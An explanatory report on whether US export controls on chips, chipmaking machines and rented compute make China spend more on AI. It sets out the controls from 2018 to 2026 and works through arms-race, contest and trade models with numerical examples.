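# Do export controls make rival governments spend more on AI? Models and evidence

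## The question, the controls and the kinds of spending

An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of certain goods, software or services to certain countries or buyers, or requires a license for it. Since 2019 the United States has used such rules to limit China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. From November 2026 the rules also limit access to computing power that Chinese companies rent in third countries. US officials justify the controls mainly on military grounds. The controls may also change how much China spends on its own chip and AI industries, but analysts disagree about how.

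*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls have partly backfired. China already subsidised its chip industry heavily, and on this account losing foreign supply turned a costly programme into an all-out national effort. The main example is Huawei, the telecommunications company that lost access to US technology in 2019. By 2024 Huawei was launching products with advanced chips again, and its Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from China and only 5 from elsewhere.

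*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington think tank, replies that China was building its chip industry anyway. Beijing has funded chip factories, equipment makers and designers since 2014 through its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". It wrote chip self-sufficiency into the Made in China 2025 plan and its five-year plans years before the first US controls on semiconductors. FDD holds that the controls only slow this programme, because they withhold inputs that China cannot yet reliably produce.

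These positions conflict less than they appear to. FDD dates the programme's start to 2014, but the controls could still have made it grow faster after 2022. CSIS gives examples of what restricted companies built but doesn't estimate what they would have built if American chips had stayed on sale. A control could also speed up Chinese investment and still leave China with less computing power. Chinese analysts who spoke to the state-run Global Times took roughly this view in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). One expected a long halt in Nvidia shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips. Another thought the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last "for quite some time" and named the most advanced chipmaking machines as a remaining bottleneck.

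### What a control can cut off

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is so much of it that ordinary processors are too slow. Developers therefore use accelerators, which are chips that do thousands of calculations at the same time. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones. Developers need the computing power of these chips ("compute") both for training and for inference, which means running the finished model for its users. A large training run uses thousands of connected accelerators for weeks, so each chip's memory and links to other chips matter as well as its speed. A developer with weaker chips can partly compensate by using more of them, but FDD points out that this needs more electricity and larger data centres.

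The chips come from a small number of very expensive factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 accelerator. The factories depend on specialised machines, above all lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. China has no machines that use it, and US and allied rules restrict its purchases of the older deep ultraviolet machines.

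A government that wants to hold a rival back can stop sales of finished chips, or of the machines, parts and software that the rival needs to make its own. It can stop data centres abroad from renting compute to the rival's companies. It can also restrict what particular companies can buy. The US Commerce Department does this through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive controlled US items only under licence.

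Export controls are much easier to enforce on chipmaking machines than on chips. The machines are heavy, sell in small numbers and need expert installation and maintenance, whereas factories make chips by the million and smugglers can hide them inside other equipment. CSIS describes a case in which three men allegedly bought servers worth $390 million, with banned Nvidia chips inside, and moved them to Malaysia. Customers in China can also use chips without importing them, by renting access to a data centre in, say, Malaysia and sending work to it over a network. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that the existing "physical export controls" did not cover this practice, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

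Imported chips, rented chips and domestic chips are partial substitutes, and they become available at different speeds. A company that cannot import an accelerator can rent one abroad fairly quickly. It can also buy a Chinese one if Chinese factories make enough of them, but a new factory takes years to build and needs chipmaking machines. A ban on chips alone therefore raises demand for both foreign rental and Chinese chips. A ban on machines limits how far Chinese factories can meet that demand, and a ban on rental shifts more of it back to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Because the controls restrict different parts of the supply, there is no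 reason to expect them all to have the same effect on Chinese spending.

### The US controls, 2018 to 2026

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the rules.

The first of these controls targeted Huawei. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put the company and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the list from 16 May 2019. Sellers then needed a licence to supply them with any item subject to US export rules, and BIS would presume against granting one. The official reasons concerned alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran and did not involve AI.

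The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out controls on high-performance chips, items for Chinese supercomputers and machines for advanced chip factories. The factory controls covered plants making logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories making such chips faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge those for factories owned by multinational companies case by case. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such factories. The provisions took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October.

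A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS revised and strengthened these limits (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). In the same package, it added to the Entity List two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all.

The package that BIS announced on 2 December 2024 in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) targeted China's domestic chip production more directly. It covered 24 types of chipmaking machine and three types of software tool, the trade news site MeriTalk reported, as well as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in the announcement that the aim was "to impair the PRC's ability to indigenize the production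 of advanced technologies".

The United States both tightened and loosened its controls in 2025. The new Trump administration listed dozens more Chinese organisations in March. It also blocked sales of the H20, a weaker accelerator that Nvidia had designed for China to fit within the earlier limits, but authorised licensed sales in August. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the details. BIS began to review H200 applications individually in January 2026. The 25 per cent fee on the sales is charged as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

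By November 2026, around 600,000 H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

The most recent control deals with rented compute. BIS filed it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when it was published on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the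 bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned buyers. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through third countries. Stan (2026) reported in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that Chinese companies can still rent capacity inside the United States and use foreign compute for content recommendation.

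More controls may follow. On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips are reaching China "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told the same hearing that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Supporters of chip sales often apply that principle to China, arguing that a customer who can buy American chips has less reason to pay for a substitute. FDD disagrees and expects Beijing to stockpile whatever it can buy and keep developing substitutes.

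### Four kinds of spending

Claims that China "spends more" because of the controls often mix quantities that different people decide on, for different reasons.

| Kind of spending | Who decides | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| State subsidy to chipmaking | Central and local governments, often through investment funds | Shares in chip companies, cheap loans, tax relief, support for factories and machines |
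| State spending on AI | Ministries, local governments, public research bodies | Research grants, public computing centres, AI systems for government use |
| Private capital expenditure | Internet, cloud and chip companies | Lasting assets such as data centres, accelerators and factories |
| Research spending by firms | The same companies | Engineers' pay, chip design, trial production, software |

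Only the two state rows bear directly on whether governments spend more. Companies respond to a control because it changes what they can buy and what their rivals can sell, and they may respond even if government budgets stay the same. The categories also overlap. A subsidy can pay for a company's research, and a government guidance fund (a state-sponsored fund that uses public money to draw in other capital) combines public and private money in one total. Adding all four rows would therefore count some of the money twice.

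Controls can also move spending between rows of the table, or out of it, with no change in effort. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and the Chinese buyers' spending on them was largely capital expenditure. If they now spend the same sum on Huawei accelerators, their capital expenditure stays flat while the Chinese chip industry gains $2.4 billion in sales. A Chinese company that rents compute in Malaysia records a running cost, and the owner of the data centre records the capital expenditure. If the November 2026 rule leads that company to build at home instead, Chinese capital expenditure will rise even if the company gains no compute.

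Governments can also change how they divide a budget. CSIS reports that Beijing used to concentrate its support on chip manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would stay available, and that it now also commits very large sums to semiconductor research. Data on factory subsidies alone would not include the research money.

### The spending response

The effect at issue is a difference between two amounts, only one of which anyone can observe. For a given kind of spending in year *t*, the spending response is

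*R*(*t*) = *S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)

where *S*₁ is what the country spent after the restriction and *S*₀ is what it would have spent in the same year without it. Official accounts and company reports can at best supply *S*₁, and the researcher has to estimate *S*₀.

The measured response depends heavily on that estimate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government spends 100 in the year before a control and 130 two years later. If spending would otherwise have stayed at 100, the response is 30. If spending was already growing by 10 a year, it would have reached 120 anyway, and the response is 10. If the government had approved an expansion to 140 before the control, the response is −10, so the control reduced spending even though the published figure rose by 30.

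There are several reasons to expect *S*₀ to have risen in China. The plans that FDD cites were already in force. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rules, and technology companies in countries that faced no controls went on to raise their AI investment sharply. Reverse causation is also a problem, because Washington chose its targets partly because China was spending on them. When BIS announced the 2022 rules, one of its officials said that China had "poured resources into developing supercomputing capabilities" and sought to lead the world in AI by 2030. If governments tend to impose controls in response to ambitious programmes, spending will tend to be high after controls even if the controls have no effect.

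Timing and prices also distort the figures. Companies that expect a restriction buy early, which raises spending before the control and lowers it afterwards, so a simple comparison of the two periods will understate the response. Higher prices can cause the opposite error, because buyers spend more for the same number of chips. CSIS notes that the first controls caused price spikes for some types of chip, and FDD notes that smuggled parts often sell at large markups. The H200 tariff may also have raised the cost of legal purchases.

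Researchers can partly get around these problems for individual companies by comparing firms on the Entity List with similar firms that are not on it. They cannot do the same for the Chinese government, because it has no close counterpart that never faced the controls.

China's response to the H200 shows how hard it is to estimate what China would have spent without export controls. The United States relaxed its control on the chip, but China still limited imports. That fits FDD's view that self-reliance is a fixed policy that depends little on American decisions. It fits equally well with the idea that earlier controls taught Chinese officials not to count on American supply. If so, part of the response to the 2019 and 2022 controls continues even when a particular chip is on sale, and comparing Chinese spending in strict and relaxed periods would show little difference and miss most of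 the effect. Researchers therefore need to specify whether they are estimating spending without the latest rule or spending if the United States had never imposed controls.

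## Models of how one government's spending depends on its rival's

Nobody can observe what China would have spent without the controls, but a model can show whether a control should raise or lower a rival's spending, and under what assumptions. Many models of rival governments contain a reaction function, a rule that gives one government's spending for each level of the other's. A control can shift this function for the rival by changing the rival's costs or reasons to spend. It can also change how much the imposing country spends, and the rival then reacts to that.

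### Richardson's arms race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the model that grew out of this work. Two countries have arms levels *x* and *y*, which change over time according to

*dx*/*dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

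*dy*/*dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

In these equations, *x* is the annual spending of the country that imposes an export control, and *y* is its rival's. The left side of each equation is the speed at which spending rises. The term *ky* is the first country's reaction to its rival's spending, and a larger *k* means a stronger reaction. The term −*ax*, which Richardson called fatigue, represents the fact that the more a country already spends, the harder it is to add more. The constant *g* is grievance, a push to spend that doesn't depend on the rival's arms, and it is negative if the country is content. For the rival, *l*, *b* and *h* correspond to *k*, *a* and *g*.

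Spending stops changing when both speeds are zero, so that

*ax* = *ky* + *g* and *by* = *lx* + *h*.

These two straight lines are the reaction functions. Substituting *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*b* into the first and solving for *x*, then doing the same for *y*, gives the steady state:

*x** = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

*y** = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

Whether spending actually settles there depends on the four reaction and fatigue constants. Let *X* and *Y* be the distances of each country's spending from the steady state. The grievances cancel out, leaving *dX*/*dt* = *kY* − *aX* and *dY*/*dt* = *lX* − *bY*. Solutions that grow or shrink at a constant rate *λ* must satisfy

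*λ*² + (*a* + *b*)*λ* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0.

Both roots of this equation are real. Their sum, −(*a* + *b*), is negative, and their product is *ab* − *kl*. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, the product is positive, so both roots are negative and the distances shrink toward zero. If *ab* is less than *kl*, one root is positive and spending moves away from the steady state. Spending therefore settles at the steady state only when the two countries' fatigue outweighs their reactions to each other.

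Suppose that *k* = *l* = 0.5, *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10. Then *ab* − *kl* = 0.75, and both countries spend 20 in the steady state. If a control raises the rival's grievance *h* to 16, the rival spends 28 in the new steady state and the restricting country spends 24. Had the restricting country stayed at 20, the rival would have spent only 26. But the restricting country responds to 26 by spending 23, the rival then spends 27.5, and so on in ever smaller steps. Six of the rival's eight extra units are a direct response to the control, and the other two come from escalation. The restricting country also spends four units more, although its own grievance never changed.

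A control also makes chips and machines harder to get, which one could represent as a rise in the rival's fatigue *b* rather than in its grievance *h*. With *h* still at 10 and *b* at 1.25, the rival's spending falls to 15 and the restricting country's to 17.5. If *h* rises to 16 at the same time, the rival spends 21, barely more than before the control. To predict a control's effect from these equations, someone must first decide which constants change and by how much. Smith adds that *a* and *b* have no agreed meaning, because they could represent exhaustion, slow adjustment towards a target or bureaucratic inertia without changing the equations.

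According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson came to define each side's *x* or *y* as its defence budget minus its exports to the other side, treating trade as cooperation that offsets the threat from arms. Under this definition, cutting exports by £10 million at first alarms the rival as much as adding £10 million of arms.

He tested this version on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If the two alliances had the same constants, as he assumed, the yearly increase should plot as a straight line against total spending, and the four increases fit such a line closely. Its slope implied that *k* exceeded *a* by about 0.73 a year, which makes the race unstable. The line reached zero growth at about £195 million. A race begins above that level, which less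 trade would lower, and on these figures the alliances had already passed it by 1909.

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Their close fit to the alliances' spending is weak evidence that the alliances were reacting to each other. As Smith points out, budgets can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, and later statistical work has found only limited support for stable equations of this type.

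Arms race models may not apply to AI at all. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, which governments cannot count like warships, and that military spending on it grows far more slowly than budgets do in real arms races. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), he thinks the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

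Still, the equations help show that CSIS and FDD disagree about whether the controls raised China's *h* or it was already large.

### A contest for a prize

Richardson's governments react without weighing costs against benefits. In a contest model they do weigh them. Two countries compete for a prize, which could be military or commercial leadership in AI. Country 1 imposes the control and country 2 is its rival. They buy amounts of capability *q*₁ and *q*₂, such as usable computing power, and each country's chance of winning is its share of the total. The rival values the prize at *V*₂ and pays *c*₂ for each unit of capability, so its expected gain is

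*V*₂*q*₂/(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *c*₂*q*₂.

Economists call this a Tullock contest. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) reviews versions in which the players differ in strength and in how much they want the prize. An export control could change both for the rival. It raises the cost of AI capability and may raise the value of having an industry that no foreign government can cut off.

An extra unit of capability raises the rival's chance of winning by *q*₁/(*q*₁ + *q*₂)². The rival keeps buying until the value of that extra chance equals the cost of the unit, and country 1 does the same:

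*V*₂*q*₁/(*q*₁ + *q*₂)² = *c*₂ and *V*₁*q*₂/(*q*₁ + *q*₂)² = *c*₁.

Let *w*₁ = *V*₁/*c*₁ and *w*₂ = *V*₂/*c*₂. These are the amounts of capability that each country could buy with the full value of its prize. Dividing one condition by the other shows that *q*₂/*q*₁ = *w*₂/*w*₁, and putting this back into the conditions gives the equilibrium:

*q*₁ = *w*₁²*w*₂/(*w*₁ + *w*₂)²

*q*₂ = *w*₁*w*₂²/(*w*₁ + *w*₂)²

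The rival's spending, *c*₂*q*₂, equals *V*₂ times the rival's chance of winning times country 1's chance. The product of the two chances is largest, at one quarter, when the contest is even, and it shrinks as the contest becomes more lopsided.

In the following cases *V*₁ = 100 and *c*₁ = 1 throughout.

| Case | *V*₂ | *c*₂ | Rival's capability | Rival's spending | Country 1's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
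| Before the control | 100 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Control doubles the rival's cost | 100 | 2 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Old spending restored | 109 | 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 22.9 |
| Prize also worth more to the rival | 150 | 2 | 18.4 | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| Old capability restored | 200 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

If the control only doubles the rival's cost, the rival spends a little less and gets less than half as much capability as before. If the control also raises the value of the prize to 150, the rival spends 47 per cent more than before the control, but its capability is 27 per cent lower. In this second case, a researcher would conclude from the budget figures alone that the control had caused a backlash, and from the computing figures alone that it had worked.

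With *c*₂ = 2, the rival spends 50 × [*V*₂/(100 + *V*₂/2)]², which equals the 25 it spent before the control when *V*₂ is about 109. To regain its old capability of 25 units, the rival must spend 50, which requires a *V*₂ of 200. Between these two values, it spends more than it did before the control but has less capability. Since a 9 per cent rise in the value of the prize is enough to restore spending, higher Chinese budgets would be poor evidence that the controls had failed to reduce China's computing power.

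These numbers depend on a constant cost per unit. If the rival cannot buy certain machines at any price, its cost per unit rises steeply as it tries to expand, and even a *V*₂ of 200 would not restore its capability. The model also does not determine how much a control raises *V*₂. A control might raise it through import substitution, because a ban on foreign chips leaves domestic producers with more customers.

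### When rivals match each other and when a laggard gives up

In Richardson's equations, *k* and *l* are positive, so each country always answers higher spending with higher spending. The contest model allows a country to give up. Solving the rival's condition for *q*₂ gives its reaction function:

*q*₂ = √(*w*₂*q*₁) − *q*₁, or zero if *q*₁ is at least *w*₂.

With *w*₂ = 100, the rival increases its capability from 24 units to 25 when country 1 goes from 16 units to 25. It then cuts back as country 1 grows further, to 24 units when country 1 has 36, 16 when country 1 has 64, and none when country 1 has 100. A little more capability changes the odds a lot when the two countries are close, but a country far behind gains only a small extra chance by spending more, so it does better to save the money.

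Doubling *c*₂ halves *w*₂ to 50. The rival then starts cutting its spending when country 1 passes 12.5 units, and stops spending when country 1 reaches 50. If the control also raises *V*₂ to 150, the rival doesn't stop until country 1 reaches 75. A control that discourages a laggard from spending by raising its costs can therefore also encourage it to spend by strengthening its motive.

A control on a country that is ahead can instead raise its spending. Suppose the rival started with a cost of 0.5, half of country 1's. It would have a two-thirds chance of winning and would spend 22.2. Doubling its cost to 1 makes the contest even and raises its spending to 25, although it values the prize no more than before. Whether higher costs reduce China's spending therefore depends partly on how far behind it is, and the answer may differ between chipmaking machines and AI models.

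The effect of a change in motivation also depends on whether it occurs in the leader or the laggard. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti 1999) shows that when the weaker player comes to value the prize more, both players spend more. When the stronger player comes to value it more, the stronger player spends more and the weaker one spends less. In the table, country 1's spending rises from 22.2 to 24.5 when its weaker rival's valuation rises from 100 to 150. An export control that alarms a lagging rival into valuing the prize more can therefore also increase spending by the country that imposed it.

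If the two countries choose at the same time, neither drops out completely. But a leader may be able to commit first, for example by signing contracts for data centres that it cannot easily cancel. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, Dixit (1987) found that a favourite who can commit will choose more effort than in a simultaneous contest, whereas an underdog who can commit will choose less. If the control only doubles the rival's cost, country 1's best commitment is 50 units, exactly enough to make the rival give up. This result depends on how much the rival values the prize. If the rival values it at 150, country 1 does best to commit to 33.3 units, and the rival stays in and spends 33.3 too.

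### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also model a race between two countries, but here the countries choose how fast to move. Their report, published by the American research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for people on most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, with the same information and view of the risks.

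Exactly one country develops AGI. It receives *A*, and the other receives a positive amount *B*. Two countries that choose the same strategy are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is *p*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *D* when AGI arrives. It represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the system or conflict between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are then:

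| This country's choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* − *D* |
| Accelerated | (1 − *p*)*A* + *pB* − *D* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *D* |

If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating adds (0.5 − *p*)(*A* − *B*) to this country's payoff and subtracts *D*. When the gain is larger than *D*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *p* = 0.25, the gain is 20. With *D* = 10, two countries at baseline get 60 each, but either could get 70 by accelerating alone. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each.

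With *D* = 30, accelerating alone yields only 50, so caution becomes stable if each country expects it from the other. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once one country has accelerated, both face the danger whatever the other does, and holding back would only lose the other its chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

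Another version of the model has many rounds, and AGI may or may not arrive in each one. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from gradual progress. Restraint is easier to sustain when those returns favour the baseline strategy and when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. If countries can also punish each other for accelerating, they may hold back for fear of retaliation, but only if they can detect a breach.

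The RAND model does not predict how much either government will spend, because a country can accelerate on an unchanged budget by moving people and computing power away from safety work. The report mentions export controls only as background. If they were added to the model, they would affect the rival's choice by changing its odds. Suppose a control cut the rival's chance from 50 to 30 per cent when both stay at baseline, and from 75 to 50 per cent when the rival accelerates alone. Accelerating would then raise its chance by 20 percentage points instead of 25, and its gain would fall from 20 to 16. A control that made speed more decisive for the country behind would increase the gain instead, so knowing that a control weakens the rival is not enough to tell whether the rival will accelerate.

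### Recent models with investment as a choice

Other recent models address spending more directly, but several leave out export controls. The draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) models two teams that can invest in AI capabilities or in safety. The leader can deter the follower with either kind of investment. In a simpler model in the same draft, a leader with a larger head start needs less effort to keep the follower out. An export control might lengthen that head start, but Currie takes the head start as given. *Industrial Policy with Network Externalities* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) includes research investment in a model of two trading countries, but the policy it studies is government support for a sector whose products become more useful as more people adopt them.

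*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains another prisoner's dilemma, in which each economy chooses how much to invest in safety and its security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, an extra unit of capability adds the same amount to an economy's security whatever its rival has, so neither side has a reason to match the other's increases. Even strong rivalry therefore produces a spending response only if the rival's gains make a country's own next unit of capability more valuable.

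*AI Sovereignty* (2026) maps how nations invest in the inputs to AI, with long and unequal delays before the new capacity arrives. It allows for a competitor trying to stop a nation from filling its gaps, but the model is a causal diagram and does not produce amounts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) studies how long agreements to slow AI development could last. It treats the growth of computing power as given and does not solve for investment.

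Two recent models explicitly include the denial of technology and let the target choose how to respond. In *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025), a technology leader first decides whether to pass its technology to a laggard. Both countries then divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods, and the technology helps produce both. If peace holds, each country consumes its own goods. If conflict breaks out, they compete for their combined output, and each receives a share equal to its share of the weapons.

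In this model, both countries arm more after a transfer, so refusing one keeps arming lower. In the extreme case where conflict is certain, each country puts a quarter of the two countries' combined resources into weapons, as long as the laggard has that much. If a transfer raises those resources from 200 to 240, each country's weapons rise from 50 to 60, because there is more to fight over. The leader is more likely to refuse when the laggard starts far behind and conflict is likely, since the laggard would then put much of its new productivity into weapons.

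This is the opposite of the backlash that CSIS describes, but the setting that Camacho and colleagues model makes a mild response more likely. The laggard in their model never had the technology, whereas Chinese companies had been buying American chips for years. The laggard also can't develop the technology itself. They test their theory on cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018, which are evidence about when leaders share technology, not about whether refusing to share it reduces arming.

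Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, model US export controls on China directly, as a tax on exports, and treat research spending as a choice. Producers in the target country face less competition from imports, so research becomes more profitable and they do more of it. But countries in the model also learn from the goods they import, and the tax cuts off part of that knowledge.

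In a simple version with two identical countries and free trade, a 1 per cent export tax changes the target's research by (*θ* + *α*)/4 per cent and its technology by −*ξ*(1 − *α*)/4 per cent. Here *θ* measures how strongly trade responds to costs, *α* is the share of spending that goes to the affected sector, and *ξ* measures how well extra research turns into new knowledge. The paper sets *θ* at 5.38 for computers and electronics and *ξ* at 0.9. If *α* is 0.1, the tax raises research by about 1.4 per cent but lowers technology by about 0.2 per cent, so effort rises while capability falls, as in the contest model. When Ma and colleagues remove learning through imports from the model, the target's technology improves instead.

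They then fit a larger model to 23 sectors and trade data for 2015 to 2019, and apply a 30 per cent export tax to six sectors with both civilian and military uses. China's research rises by 7.2 per cent in transport equipment other than motor vehicles, and by less than 1 per cent in chemicals and machinery. In computers and electronics, the sector that includes chips, research falls by 1.2 per cent and technology by 2.2 per cent. With a 100 per cent tax, research in that sector falls by 2.5 per cent and technology by 4.6 per cent. A likely reason is that Chinese electronics companies use many imported components, which are not included in the simple version of the model. When components become more expensive, so do the companies' products, and this reduces the sales that fund research.

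American research in the sector also falls, by about 1 per cent. In a revised version of the paper, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) again find that the controls slow technological progress in both countries.

The result for electronics suggests that a chip control does not necessarily lead to more spending. But it concerns private research, which in the model depends on expected profits. A government that wants domestic chips for security reasons may pay for research that loses money. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Camacho and colleagues model a government that decides how much to subsidise its chip industry after losing access to foreign supply.

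## How losing access to imports changes the return on domestic investment

Export controls can also change investment when nobody fears the rival. If foreign chips become expensive or unavailable, Chinese companies that use chips pay more for computing power and so may invest less, while Chinese chipmakers can expect more customers and so may invest more.

### What buyers spend when prices rise

Let *p* be the price of an imported accelerator and *Q* the number that Chinese companies buy at that price. Their total outlay is *E* = *pQ*. The price elasticity of demand, *ε*, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent:

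*ε* = −(*dQ*/*dp*)(*p*/*Q*)

Differentiating the outlay with respect to the price gives

*dE*/*dp* = *Q* + *p*(*dQ*/*dp*) = *Q*(1 − *ε*).

Outlay therefore rises with the price only if *ε* is below one. Suppose a control doubles the price and *ε* is constant. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers take 29 per cent fewer chips and spend 41 per cent more. With an elasticity of 1.5, they take 65 per cent fewer and spend 29 per cent less. They lose computing power in both cases. (In the contest model, doubling the rival's cost lowered its spending slightly, which implies an elasticity a little above one.)

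The price elasticity of demand for AI chips could be above or below one. If prices rise, a developer that has to keep up with a competitor's model may cut other costs and buy nearly as many chips as before. A company that uses chips to answer cheap queries may find that many of those queries become unprofitable. Buyers also become more sensitive to price over time, as they find substitutes.

A complete ban works differently because companies cannot legally buy the chip at any price. Apart from smuggling, spending on it falls to zero. Companies may use the money to rent chips, buy domestic ones, or buy something else, or they may not spend it.

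### Why a closed market can make a chip programme pay

Suppose a Chinese company is deciding whether to develop an accelerator. In this invented example, the programme costs 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, the company earns a 30 per cent margin on sales. Customers spend 100 on accelerators, and while imports are available, the company would get 20 per cent of that. The expected return is 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 3, so the company would lose 7 on average and doesn't start the programme.

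A ban on imports then shrinks the market to 80, because the domestic chip is too weak for some uses, but it gives the company 90 per cent of that market. The expected return rises to 0.5 × 0.3 × 72 = 10.8, which is just enough to justify the programme. Investment therefore rises from 0 to 10, even though customers have fewer and worse chips.

The profit of 0.8 is small and depends on the ban lasting until the chip is ready. If the company puts the probability of that at *q*, it expects 10.8*q* + 3(1 − *q*), which covers the cost only if *q* is at least about 90 per cent. A US policy that blocks a chip and then licenses it months later, as happened with the H20 in 2025, would give Chinese chipmakers a weaker incentive to invest than a ban that everyone expects to be permanent. China's own limits on H200 imports have the opposite effect, since they restrict foreign competition even when the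 US allows sales.

The effect on public spending is less clear. Before the ban, a government that wanted this chip had to cover the loss of 7, and after the ban it need not pay anything. But the ban also reduces the subsidy that riskier projects need. A second programme with the same cost and margin, aimed at a separate market of the same size but with only a 20 per cent chance of success, needs a subsidy of 8.8 before the ban and 5.68 afterwards. A government willing to pay up to 8 per project would subsidise only the first programme before the ban and only the second after it, when the first would go ahead without a subsidy. Total investment would double from 10 to 20, while public spending would fall from 7 to 5.68. If the government were willing to pay only 6 per project, public spending would rise from nothing to 5.68.

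The real market changed at least as abruptly. Ma and colleagues cite a statement by Nvidia's Jensen Huang in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Nvidia did later make some licensed sales.

### What two economic models add

The protected-market effect is direct in Ma and colleagues' trade model. In the model's long-run equilibrium, each sector spends a fixed fraction of its sales on research, equal to 1/(1 + *θ*), where *θ* is the sensitivity of trade to costs. For computers and electronics, the fraction is about 16 per cent. A control therefore raises Chinese research in a sector only if it raises Chinese producers' sales.

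Ma and colleagues estimated how much countries learn from their imports by comparing trade flows with patent citations between countries. Because citations could also cause trade, the researchers used only the part of trade that they could attribute to growth in the importing country's purchases from other countries, or to improvements in air freight. In their main estimate, 1 per cent more trade led to about 0.3 per cent more citations.

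Ma and colleagues also modelled the opposite case, using the fall in trade barriers between 1996–2000 and 2003–2007. In the model, research declined most in the Chinese sectors that faced the most new import competition, but technology in those sectors advanced faster. They cite several earlier studies of Chinese industry that found the same pattern.

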